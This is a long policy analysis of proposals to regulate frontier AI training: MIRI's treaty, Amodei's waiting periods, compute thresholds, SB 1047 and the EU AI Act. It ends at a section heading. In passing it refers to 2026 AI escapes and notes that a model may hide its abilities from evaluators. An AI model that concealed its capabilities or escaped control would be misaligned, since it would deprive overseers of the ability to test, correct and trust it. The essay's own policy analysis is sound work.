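The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Grok 4's training run used an estimated 500 times the upper limit, so the ban would end frontier training, though people could keep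 using existing models.

The treaty would also require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Such a low limit would make large training runs impractically slow on an undeclared cluster. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Better algorithms could still produce stronger models with the same compute, so the treaty would also prohibit some kinds of research. This is probably its most intrusive part, because a researcher with a new idea is much harder to find than a data centre. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

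A limit could instead depend on what models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measures. Under this if-then rule, a lab would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's own loss curve. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also described drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects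 of reinforcement learning, so a company could comply with a loss limit and still make its model much better at hacking, and the limit would give it a reason to do so.

### How Amodei's proposals moved towards training

In June 2026, Amodei proposed compulsory tests for models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three risks worse. His proposal included a power to block a model's release but not to stop its training.

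In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that by September he had come to think companies must slow the rate at which models improve so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China.

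On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law, which Parekh summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies would assess the risks every time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block internal training as well as releases.
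- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A significantly more capable model would have to wait before it could help to build the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability without matching progress in safety and security.

In five months, Amodei went from supporting a power to stop releases to supporting a power to stop training. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

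He thinks a government could slow development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by blocking new models until their safeguards are ready. CyberScoop reports that he prefers the second because it gives companies an incentive to build safer technology, and that a federal centre could decide when a pause is needed. A limit on research computing would slow careful and careless companies equally, whereas blocking models would reward careful ones, but only if officials can tell whether the safeguards work. The 2026 escapes suggest that even the developers can't always tell.

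On the same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI may become, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

The most concrete of the new ideas is the waiting period, which Amodei recommends the law set at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, as The Straits Times pointed out, and calls this an experiment and says the period may get longer. During those 14 days, the company will not use a new frontier model for research to make future models more capable, though it can use the model for safety and security work.

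Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These steps set the company back somewhat, but they are voluntary, and in February Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

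METR, the evaluator now working inside Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A 60-day wait before using a new model would set the company back much less than 60 days, because researchers would go on using the previous model. To use invented figures, if the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI and the new one makes it twice as fast, the wait sets the company back only 6 days. If the old model instead made research twice as fast and the new one four times as fast, the wait would set it back 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows development most when a new model is a big improvement, which is when time for testing matters most.

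Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in a detailed simulation of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". A waiting period alone seems unlikely to gain that much time, though the estimates depend on one model of a process nobody has observed, and Amodei's plan includes other measures to slow progress.

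Some critics think the whole approach is too timid. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he likens the new offer to slowing down to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Even if each generation lost the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

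Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate one, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, he would go as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. A national law might allow enough time if the extra work takes a year or two, but it could not safely allow a decade.

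### Can a law define self-improvement?

Lorica objects that nobody has defined "recursive self-improvement", which is a serious problem for a ban on it. A waiting period avoids some of this problem because it restricts what people may do with a particular model for a particular time. But Anthropic's version still allows safety research and forbids research that improves capabilities, and one piece of work can improve both safety and capabilities. For example, a better tool for finding errors in training code makes models safer and lets the company train the next one faster.

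A stricter rule would be easier to check. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests that staff use a new snapshot only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after its hash reaches an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups. An auditor would not have to judge the purpose of each research project, because almost any use in that period would break the rule. The drawback is that the company's accountants and lawyers would also have to wait to use the model.

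The developer could continue training the model in the meantime. The post argues against also blocking training, because companies would then submit fewer snapshots for testing, and because their algorithms would keep improving during the delay and could cause a sudden jump afterwards. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named model early, for example to fight an AI that was already causing harm.

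The rule would apply to models "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait. A company might claim that a new model was only a small improvement. The proposal includes a penalty if that claim turns out to be false, but someone would still have to choose the tests and decide what difference counts as substantial.

Lorica supports evaluating internal models before they help develop their successors, and thinks short delays for safety tests are a reasonable compromise. He is less convinced by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first, because ordinary customers don't give a model access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. Such a rule would also expose the public to a model to decide whether its makers could safely use it.

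### Would the companies be writing their own rules?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts the details of Amodei's plan. He says that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He asks who would pay the evaluators working in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if the evaluators earn that much, their pay will come from people with a large stake in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

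Karpf was responding to the September essay, in which companies would commit to evaluators voluntarily. A law could give the evaluators real authority and have a public agency choose them, pay them from a levy on all frontier companies, and bar them from joining those companies for a few years afterward. The pay gap would remain, as it does in banking. Lorica has a related worry about private testers. He points to the credit rating agencies that gave top ratings to bad securities before the 2008 financial crisis while taking fees from the banks that sold them. He prefers something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

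Some of Amodei's positions are hard to explain as self-interest. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that obeying a new AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. The most precise part of OpenAI's framework, by contrast, was about overriding state laws. But a company that already has outside evaluators would gain if its competitors had to admit them too, so legislators have good reason to write the law themselves.

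### Would the runs move abroad?

Moving a large training run abroad is difficult because the company would need tens of thousands of chips in another country, the electricity to run them and permission to export them. The United States could also apply its law to American companies wherever they train, and to foreign companies that want American customers. A developer might leave to escape a ban, but it is unlikely to give up the American market to avoid registering its training runs or securing its data centre properly.

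Developers who are already abroad and don't need American customers are a more serious problem. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If a 60-day wait really did delay companies by 126 days, and only American companies observed it, it would use up between about a third and two thirds of that lead. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to chips more tightly. That might preserve the lead, but it could also make Chinese leaders less willing to negotiate the kind of agreement that Lifland and MIRI consider essential.

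### What would happen to open-weight developers?

A high threshold would exempt most people who publish models, including nearly all university researchers. For the rest, whether the rules apply depends largely on what "near the frontier" means in Amodei's plan. Given the gaps of 93 and 177 days in early December, a law covering companies within three months of the frontier would miss the makers of both the best Chinese and the best American open-weight models, while a six-month limit would include both.

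Some duties are poorly suited to open-weight models, because the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw them. A licence that required the ability to withdraw a model would effectively ban publishing weights. That would be a loss, because outside researchers can study an open-weight model without permission, and small companies can use it without depending on a large one.

Testing before publication suits open-weight models better, and it matters more for them than for closed models. Evaluators should test the model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. If that version could substantially help someone make a pathogen, the only effective precaution would be to keep the weights private.

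## Is the amount of computing a good way to decide which models to regulate?

Any regulation of training runs needs a rule for which developers it covers, and most laws and proposals base that rule on training compute. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's 2025 law sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, as SB 1047 would have done. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used 10^26.

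### How to estimate training compute

A developer can estimate a language model's training compute before training begins, using two numbers the developer has to choose anyway. The usual formula is C = 6ND, where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, it does two operations for each parameter, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total. The training algorithm then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to work out how to change the parameter. The formula ignores some smaller computations, such as comparing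 the tokens in a passage with one another. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold and about a third of California's. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which is nearly the same size, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

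The other method starts from the chips. If 50,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they perform 2 × 10^19 a second. They pass the EU's threshold in less than six days and reach 10^26 operations in 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the 58-day run would cost about $139 million. An inspector can check one method against the other. If a company's chip records suggest 10^26 FLOP, but the model and data it has declared need only 10^25, the company would need to explain the difference.

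### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose that regulators use compute to choose which models to examine, then use closer tests to decide what the developer must do. They reason that more compute usually lowers a model's pretraining loss, that models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. Because none of these relationships is exact, they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

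They still prefer compute as a filter, mainly for practical reasons. A company plans its compute before the run, so a law can require strong security from the first day of training. Evading the rule is difficult because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a worse model. A cloud provider can count the chips a customer used without seeing its code or data. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. They estimated in 2024, on rather optimistic assumptions about price, that a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, so a threshold at that level would spare start-ups and universities.

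Critics of compute thresholds often say that governments should test models directly for dangerous abilities. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that somebody would still have to choose which models to test, and that testing all of them would ruin many start-ups. It proposed a threshold between the compute used to train GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5. If tests found nothing dangerous above the threshold, the government could raise it.

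Abilities can improve suddenly as models grow, which is also a reason to look at each larger generation even if the last one was harmless. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or multiply, but that the ability jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article also suggests that, even without a statutory threshold, courts could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

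So far, outsiders have rarely checked companies' compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the US, the EU and the UK all relied on companies to report their own. When Epoch AI listed 33 models that it thought had passed 10^25 by mid-2025, it had high-precision estimates for only nine. For many of the others, it estimated compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models with known compute. An estimate that rough can distinguish a giant model from a small one, but it can't reliably show whether a model near the threshold has crossed it.

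### What counts as training?

Heim and Koessler would count only the computing used in pretraining, because fine-tuning was a tiny part of the total when they wrote and developers or their customers might repeat it many times. The EU counts almost all computing that improves a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data.

Whether a threshold counts post-training as well as pretraining matters more now that post-training takes a larger share of the computing. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if both are counted, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26.

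Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. A run may fail halfway and restart from an earlier snapshot, and a law has to specify whether the lost computing counts. If a model keeps learning after release, its training may never end. A company might also use a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then train a successor that stays under the threshold. They think lawmakers could answer these questions, but that states would answer them differently and companies would plan their runs around the answers.

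### Does more compute mean more danger?

The best-known critic of thresholds is the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who wrote *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that risk does not rise steadily with training compute, and that thresholds leave out the abilities a model gains from how people use it. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misdescribed the existing rules, which mostly use thresholds to trigger reports and tests. That is a fair defence of those rules, but not of a treaty that banned all training above a fixed amount of compute.

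Hooker's first point has held up fairly well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet does better on many tests. Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If both are right, GPT-5 was below 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold set there to cover the generation after GPT-4 would have missed it. Conversely, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

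These are all very large models, though, and a first filter only has to separate them from thousands of much smaller ones, not rank them correctly. Compute still does this reasonably well for models that developers train from scratch and that answer quickly. Better methods, copying and longer reasoning cause more serious problems.

### Better methods move the line in two directions

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, but nobody knows the rate well. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research in which better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per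 Year* tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability.

The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column is based on one chip, which performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year at the speed assumed above.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 is enough | Time until one chip could do the training in a year |
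|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 9.7 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.9 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.2 years |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues and that everyone benefits equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the second assumption, because much of the gain it measured came from designs that help most in very large runs. According to Epoch AI, a modern design in its experiments reduced the computing needed, compared with an older design, by a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this pattern holds, small developers gain less than average from new methods. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, far less than any frontier model uses in training.

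*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that if a dangerous model can be trained with less compute, governments will have to lower the threshold. But a fixed threshold covers more models every year, which is a reason to raise it. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25, from 12 organisations. Only two had estimates above 10^26, the first being xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario for 2030 and 528 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

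A register could easily hold 200 models, but testing them all would be much harder. If a team of outside evaluators needed six weeks for each model, the work would take about 25 team-years, much of it probably spent on models well behind the frontier. The largest training runs are also already far above the threshold. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos 5, which is 13 times California's threshold.

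A compute threshold can serve two purposes, which require moving it in opposite directions. The first is to find new dangers when they first appear, usually in the largest models. The compute used to train those models has grown about 5-fold a year, so a threshold that started at 10^26 operations would have to rise to 5 × 10^26 after one year to stay equally selective. The second is to track a known danger as it spreads to smaller models. If better methods reduce the compute needed for the same capability 10-fold each year, the threshold would have to fall to 10^25 after one year. The two thresholds would be 50 times apart after one year and 2,500 times apart after two, so a government that wants to serve both purposes needs two thresholds, with lighter duties at the lower one.

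### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation further weakens the link between ability and compute, because a small student model can gain much of a large teacher model's ability with little compute. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT but took only 3 percent as much compute to train. A threshold applied to the student would not count the compute used to train the teacher.

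Counting the computing used to generate the teacher's answers, as the EU does with synthetic data, adds little to the student's total. Generating text takes only two of the six operations per parameter that training takes for each token, because the teacher isn't learning from the text. If a 400-billion-parameter teacher writes 10 billion tokens for its student, that adds 8 × 10^21 FLOP to the student's total. This is less than a thousandth of the EU's threshold, and the teacher's own training took thousands of times more.

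Developers with few chips have a strong reason to distil. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Distillation probably explains only part of the small gap, because developers also learn from published research and each other.

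An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that its developer expected to match what 10^26 FLOP would have produced in 2024, even if it was trained with less compute. Legislators dropped that clause and required a covered model to have cost more than $100 million in compute, in addition to meeting the compute threshold, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. The dropped clause could have covered a distilled model, but developers would have had to predict the model's abilities to know whether the bill applied to them. Removing it made the bill easier to apply but left such models out.

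### Longer reasoning at the time of use

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Such models do better on many tasks when they have more time. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that within months a smaller model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put them below even the EU's threshold.

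The formula also gives the compute a model uses to write an answer, none of which counts towards training compute. A 400-billion-parameter model performs about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a 1,000-token reply takes about 8 × 10^14, or about two seconds' work for one chip at the speed assumed above. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the reasoning takes 100 times as much compute as the reply.

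Ansari suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are an illustration, and the reduction probably varies a lot between tasks. Long reasoning helps most where a model can check its own work, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is largely programming, so this weakness in compute thresholds matters for one of the dangers that regulators worry about most.

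*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes scoring models by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their training compute and the compute they use to answer. With equal weights, 100 times as much reasoning would make up for a training run 100 times smaller. But users can often choose how long a model reasons, so its score isn't fixed when training ends. A regulator could base the score on the longest reasoning that a company's service allows, but anyone running an open-weight model can raise the limit.

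In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws based on pretraining would become less effective if companies ran out of good text. He cited an estimate that the world had about 300 trillion tokens of text, while leading models used about 15 trillion. Developers usually increase model size along with data, so 20 times as much data would justify roughly 400 times as much compute. Pretraining has kept growing since then, and the largest runs have passed 10^26 operations. His concern about the laws still applies, because a company can now improve a model without a larger pretraining run.

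### Specialised biological models

Some models may be dangerous even though they use far too little compute to reach any general threshold. For example, biologists use AI to predict the shapes of proteins. Heim and Koessler say that such tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do. In mid-2025, Epoch AI looked for biological models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

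Biden's order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A laboratory with 100 of the chips above could reach it in 29 days, so it covers many more organisations. It may also pick out the wrong models, because data quality matters much more for these tools than for general-purpose ones. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for biological models. Rules on access to the most dangerous data, or on who can order synthetic DNA, seem more promising.

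### What else could trigger a rule?

The alternatives differ most in when officials can use them.

| Trigger | When officials can measure it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Estimate before the run, total afterwards | Loose link to danger |
| Cost of the run | Estimate before the run | Changes with the price of chips |
| Effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) | After researchers estimate how efficient the methods are | Estimates differ enormously |
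| Tested abilities | Roughly during training, better after post-training | Slow and expensive; a model may hide what it can do |
| Number of users | After release | Too late for harm during development |
| A company's spending or revenue | From annual accounts and plans, before any particular run | Can miss small but capable developers |

A model's tested abilities are the most direct measure of how dangerous it is. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law that applied only to developers that had found a dangerous ability would reward those that didn't look for one. A compute threshold avoids this because a company above the threshold has to run the tests whatever results it expects.

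The number of users is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, since one user may be enough to make one. It is a better guide to harms that grow with the number of people using the model, such as bad advice to people in distress. The EU already gives online platforms extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users there.

A cost threshold can keep small companies exempt as chips get cheaper. Under the later version of SB 1047, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have been covered if it cost the $139 million calculated above, but exempt at Heim and Koessler's figure of $70 million. Once prices had fallen far enough, the cost threshold, not the FLOP threshold, would have decided most cases.

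California's next law added a test of the company's size. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, a July 2025 draft reserved its main duties for developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, to spare start-ups. The final law raised the threshold to $500 million. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a frontier model and still avoid those duties.

### Regulating the company

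Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and regulate mainly the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. The rules would then apply to all its models, including small reasoning models and groups of agents that are dangerous only in combination.

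Supporters of company-wide rules compare AI companies with banks, whose products change quickly and whose safety depends on how the whole business operates. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine stays much the same after approval. Company-wide rules could also cover the theft of a secret training method or an employee who sabotages safety tests, neither of which depends on the size of a model. Since the developer would report at regular intervals, nobody would have to decide whether an updated model is legally a new one.

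A company might split itself up to keep each part under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already know how to treat related firms as one, and that a split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

They also expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold. Figures from Epoch AI make this doubtful. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, so a $1 billion trigger would probably have missed it that year. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, a rate that would pass $1 billion in about nine days. Its spending has been growing 4-fold a year, almost as fast as frontier training compute. Some of that money pays for serving customers, but research spending would have to grow much more slowly for the trigger to last. An outdated spending trigger would still add only a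 few more large companies, while an outdated compute threshold could add hundreds of models.

The more serious gap is that a spending trigger could easily miss developers that build capable models while spending little. One example is Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, whose open-weight model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in cyber ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread far behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer for that case.

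They also mention a hybrid, in which a company is covered once it has trained any model above 10^26 FLOP. I think this is better than either trigger alone for rules on internal security and staff, because one large run would also bring the company's smaller models under the rules. It would still miss a company that had only trained models below that threshold.

### Matching the duty to the measure

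As a rule of thumb, Heim and Koessler would let crude measures trigger light duties but require better evidence for burdensome ones. By this standard, 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable threshold for requiring a company to register a training run and protect the model's weights, because the company loses little if the model proves harmless. They would also let a company drop precautions that tests showed to be unnecessary, so that a safe model would not need the same safeguards forever just because it was large.

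EU law allows for exceptions to the compute threshold in both directions. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so it can reach a distilled model or a small one that reasons well. But it first has to find out, without help from the threshold, that the model exists and what it can do.

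Compute is a much weaker basis for a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, and the four that name a limit would prohibit training above levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The limits differ by a factor of a thousand partly because the proposals accept different amounts of risk, but also because little is known about the level at which training becomes dangerous. A ban set at the wrong level could either deprive people of useful models that would have been safe or leave dangerous training runs legal.

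Even a well-chosen limit would eventually stop working. *The Closing Window* warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. After about four years of progress at Epoch AI's 10-fold rate, one data-centre chip could do in a year the training that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend a massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, to prepare for a world where many people can build such models. That work would have to begin while the limit still worked.

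## What do existing laws require, and at what stage?

Laws in force in the United States and the EU that have compute thresholds impose duties on developers who exceed them, and most of those duties begin when a company uses or releases a model. Two earlier American measures included duties that began sooner, but neither measure is in force. No law in force in the United States or the EU limits how much compute a training run may use.

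### Two measures that reached into training

President Biden's order of October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including planned runs, and to describe how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The order demanded only information, and companies did not have to wait for permission. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10^26 threshold is still the reference point for most state bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws.

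California's legislature went further in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047. Before starting to train a model above the threshold, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, including by well-funded hackers, and be able to shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled. It would also have needed a written safety protocol explaining how it would test whether the model could cause critical harm and when it would order a shutdown. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full protocol.

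The developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and add safeguards, before using it for anything besides training, evaluation or legal compliance. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally. Assuming Mythos Preview was above the threshold, Anthropic would have had to finish this assessment before its staff began using the model in February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement.

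The bill also covered businesses that rent out computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. Its operator would have had to identify any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to switch off the machines the customer was renting.

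Under SB 1047, developers would not have needed a licence or any other approval to begin a training run. But the attorney general could have asked a court for an order against a developer that broke the rules, and that order could have halted a run. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a later violation. For the $139 million run in the earlier example, 10 percent is about $14 million.

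### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, dated 7 August 2024 and published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and thought the bill largely ignored demonstrable risks such as deepfakes and discrimination. She added that developers had no standard tests for whether a system could cause critical harm. The following week, Lofgren and seven other Californian members of the House wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the bill, according to a later letter from the House Science Committee Democrats.

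Lofgren's point about tests was a good one in 2024, and Toner and Fist had given the same reason for thinking compulsory tests were premature. It is an argument against making a model's release depend on a test result, but a much weaker one against the security duties that apply before training, because a company can protect its weights from thieves without knowing how dangerous the model will be.

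Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) worried that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. This second objection is the usual argument for use-based rules. He noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

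But Newsom also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and that California might need its own law if Congress failed to act. He wanted any such law to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing. Bommasani and his colleagues had asked for something similar the same month, whereas Schwarz demanded observed harm before regulation.

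In a statement on the California State Senate website, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough. He had a point, because if small models are as dangerous as large ones, that is a reason to add them to the bill rather than leave large ones unregulated. Lofgren welcomed the veto and said the issue belonged at the federal level (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). More than two years later, Congress has not passed a law on frontier models.

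### The EU's AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. CSIS lists four duties for developers of models above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 FLOP. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act also requires technical documentation and a copyright policy for general-purpose models of all sizes.

The duty that can start earliest is notifying the European Commission. The notice is due two weeks after a developer learns that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training has finished. However, the Act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so it may never cover a model that a company uses only internally.

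The four duties are worded broadly, and the details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they cannot find suitable experts. AI companies said this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the Code's working group on reducing technical risks, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework". Signatories must also report an incident within two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five if it badly breaches cybersecurity, ten if someone dies, and fifteen if it harms health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

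The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties, which are mostly use-based, will now apply from 2 December 2027 for AI in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU delayed its main use-based rules but not its model-based duties for models with systemic risk, which is the reverse of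 what most advocates of waiting recommend.

SB 1047 would have gone further than EU law at the training stage. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have considered the bill too burdensome at the time. EU legislators never considered compulsory shutdown powers or duties for companies that rent out computing.

### California's second attempt

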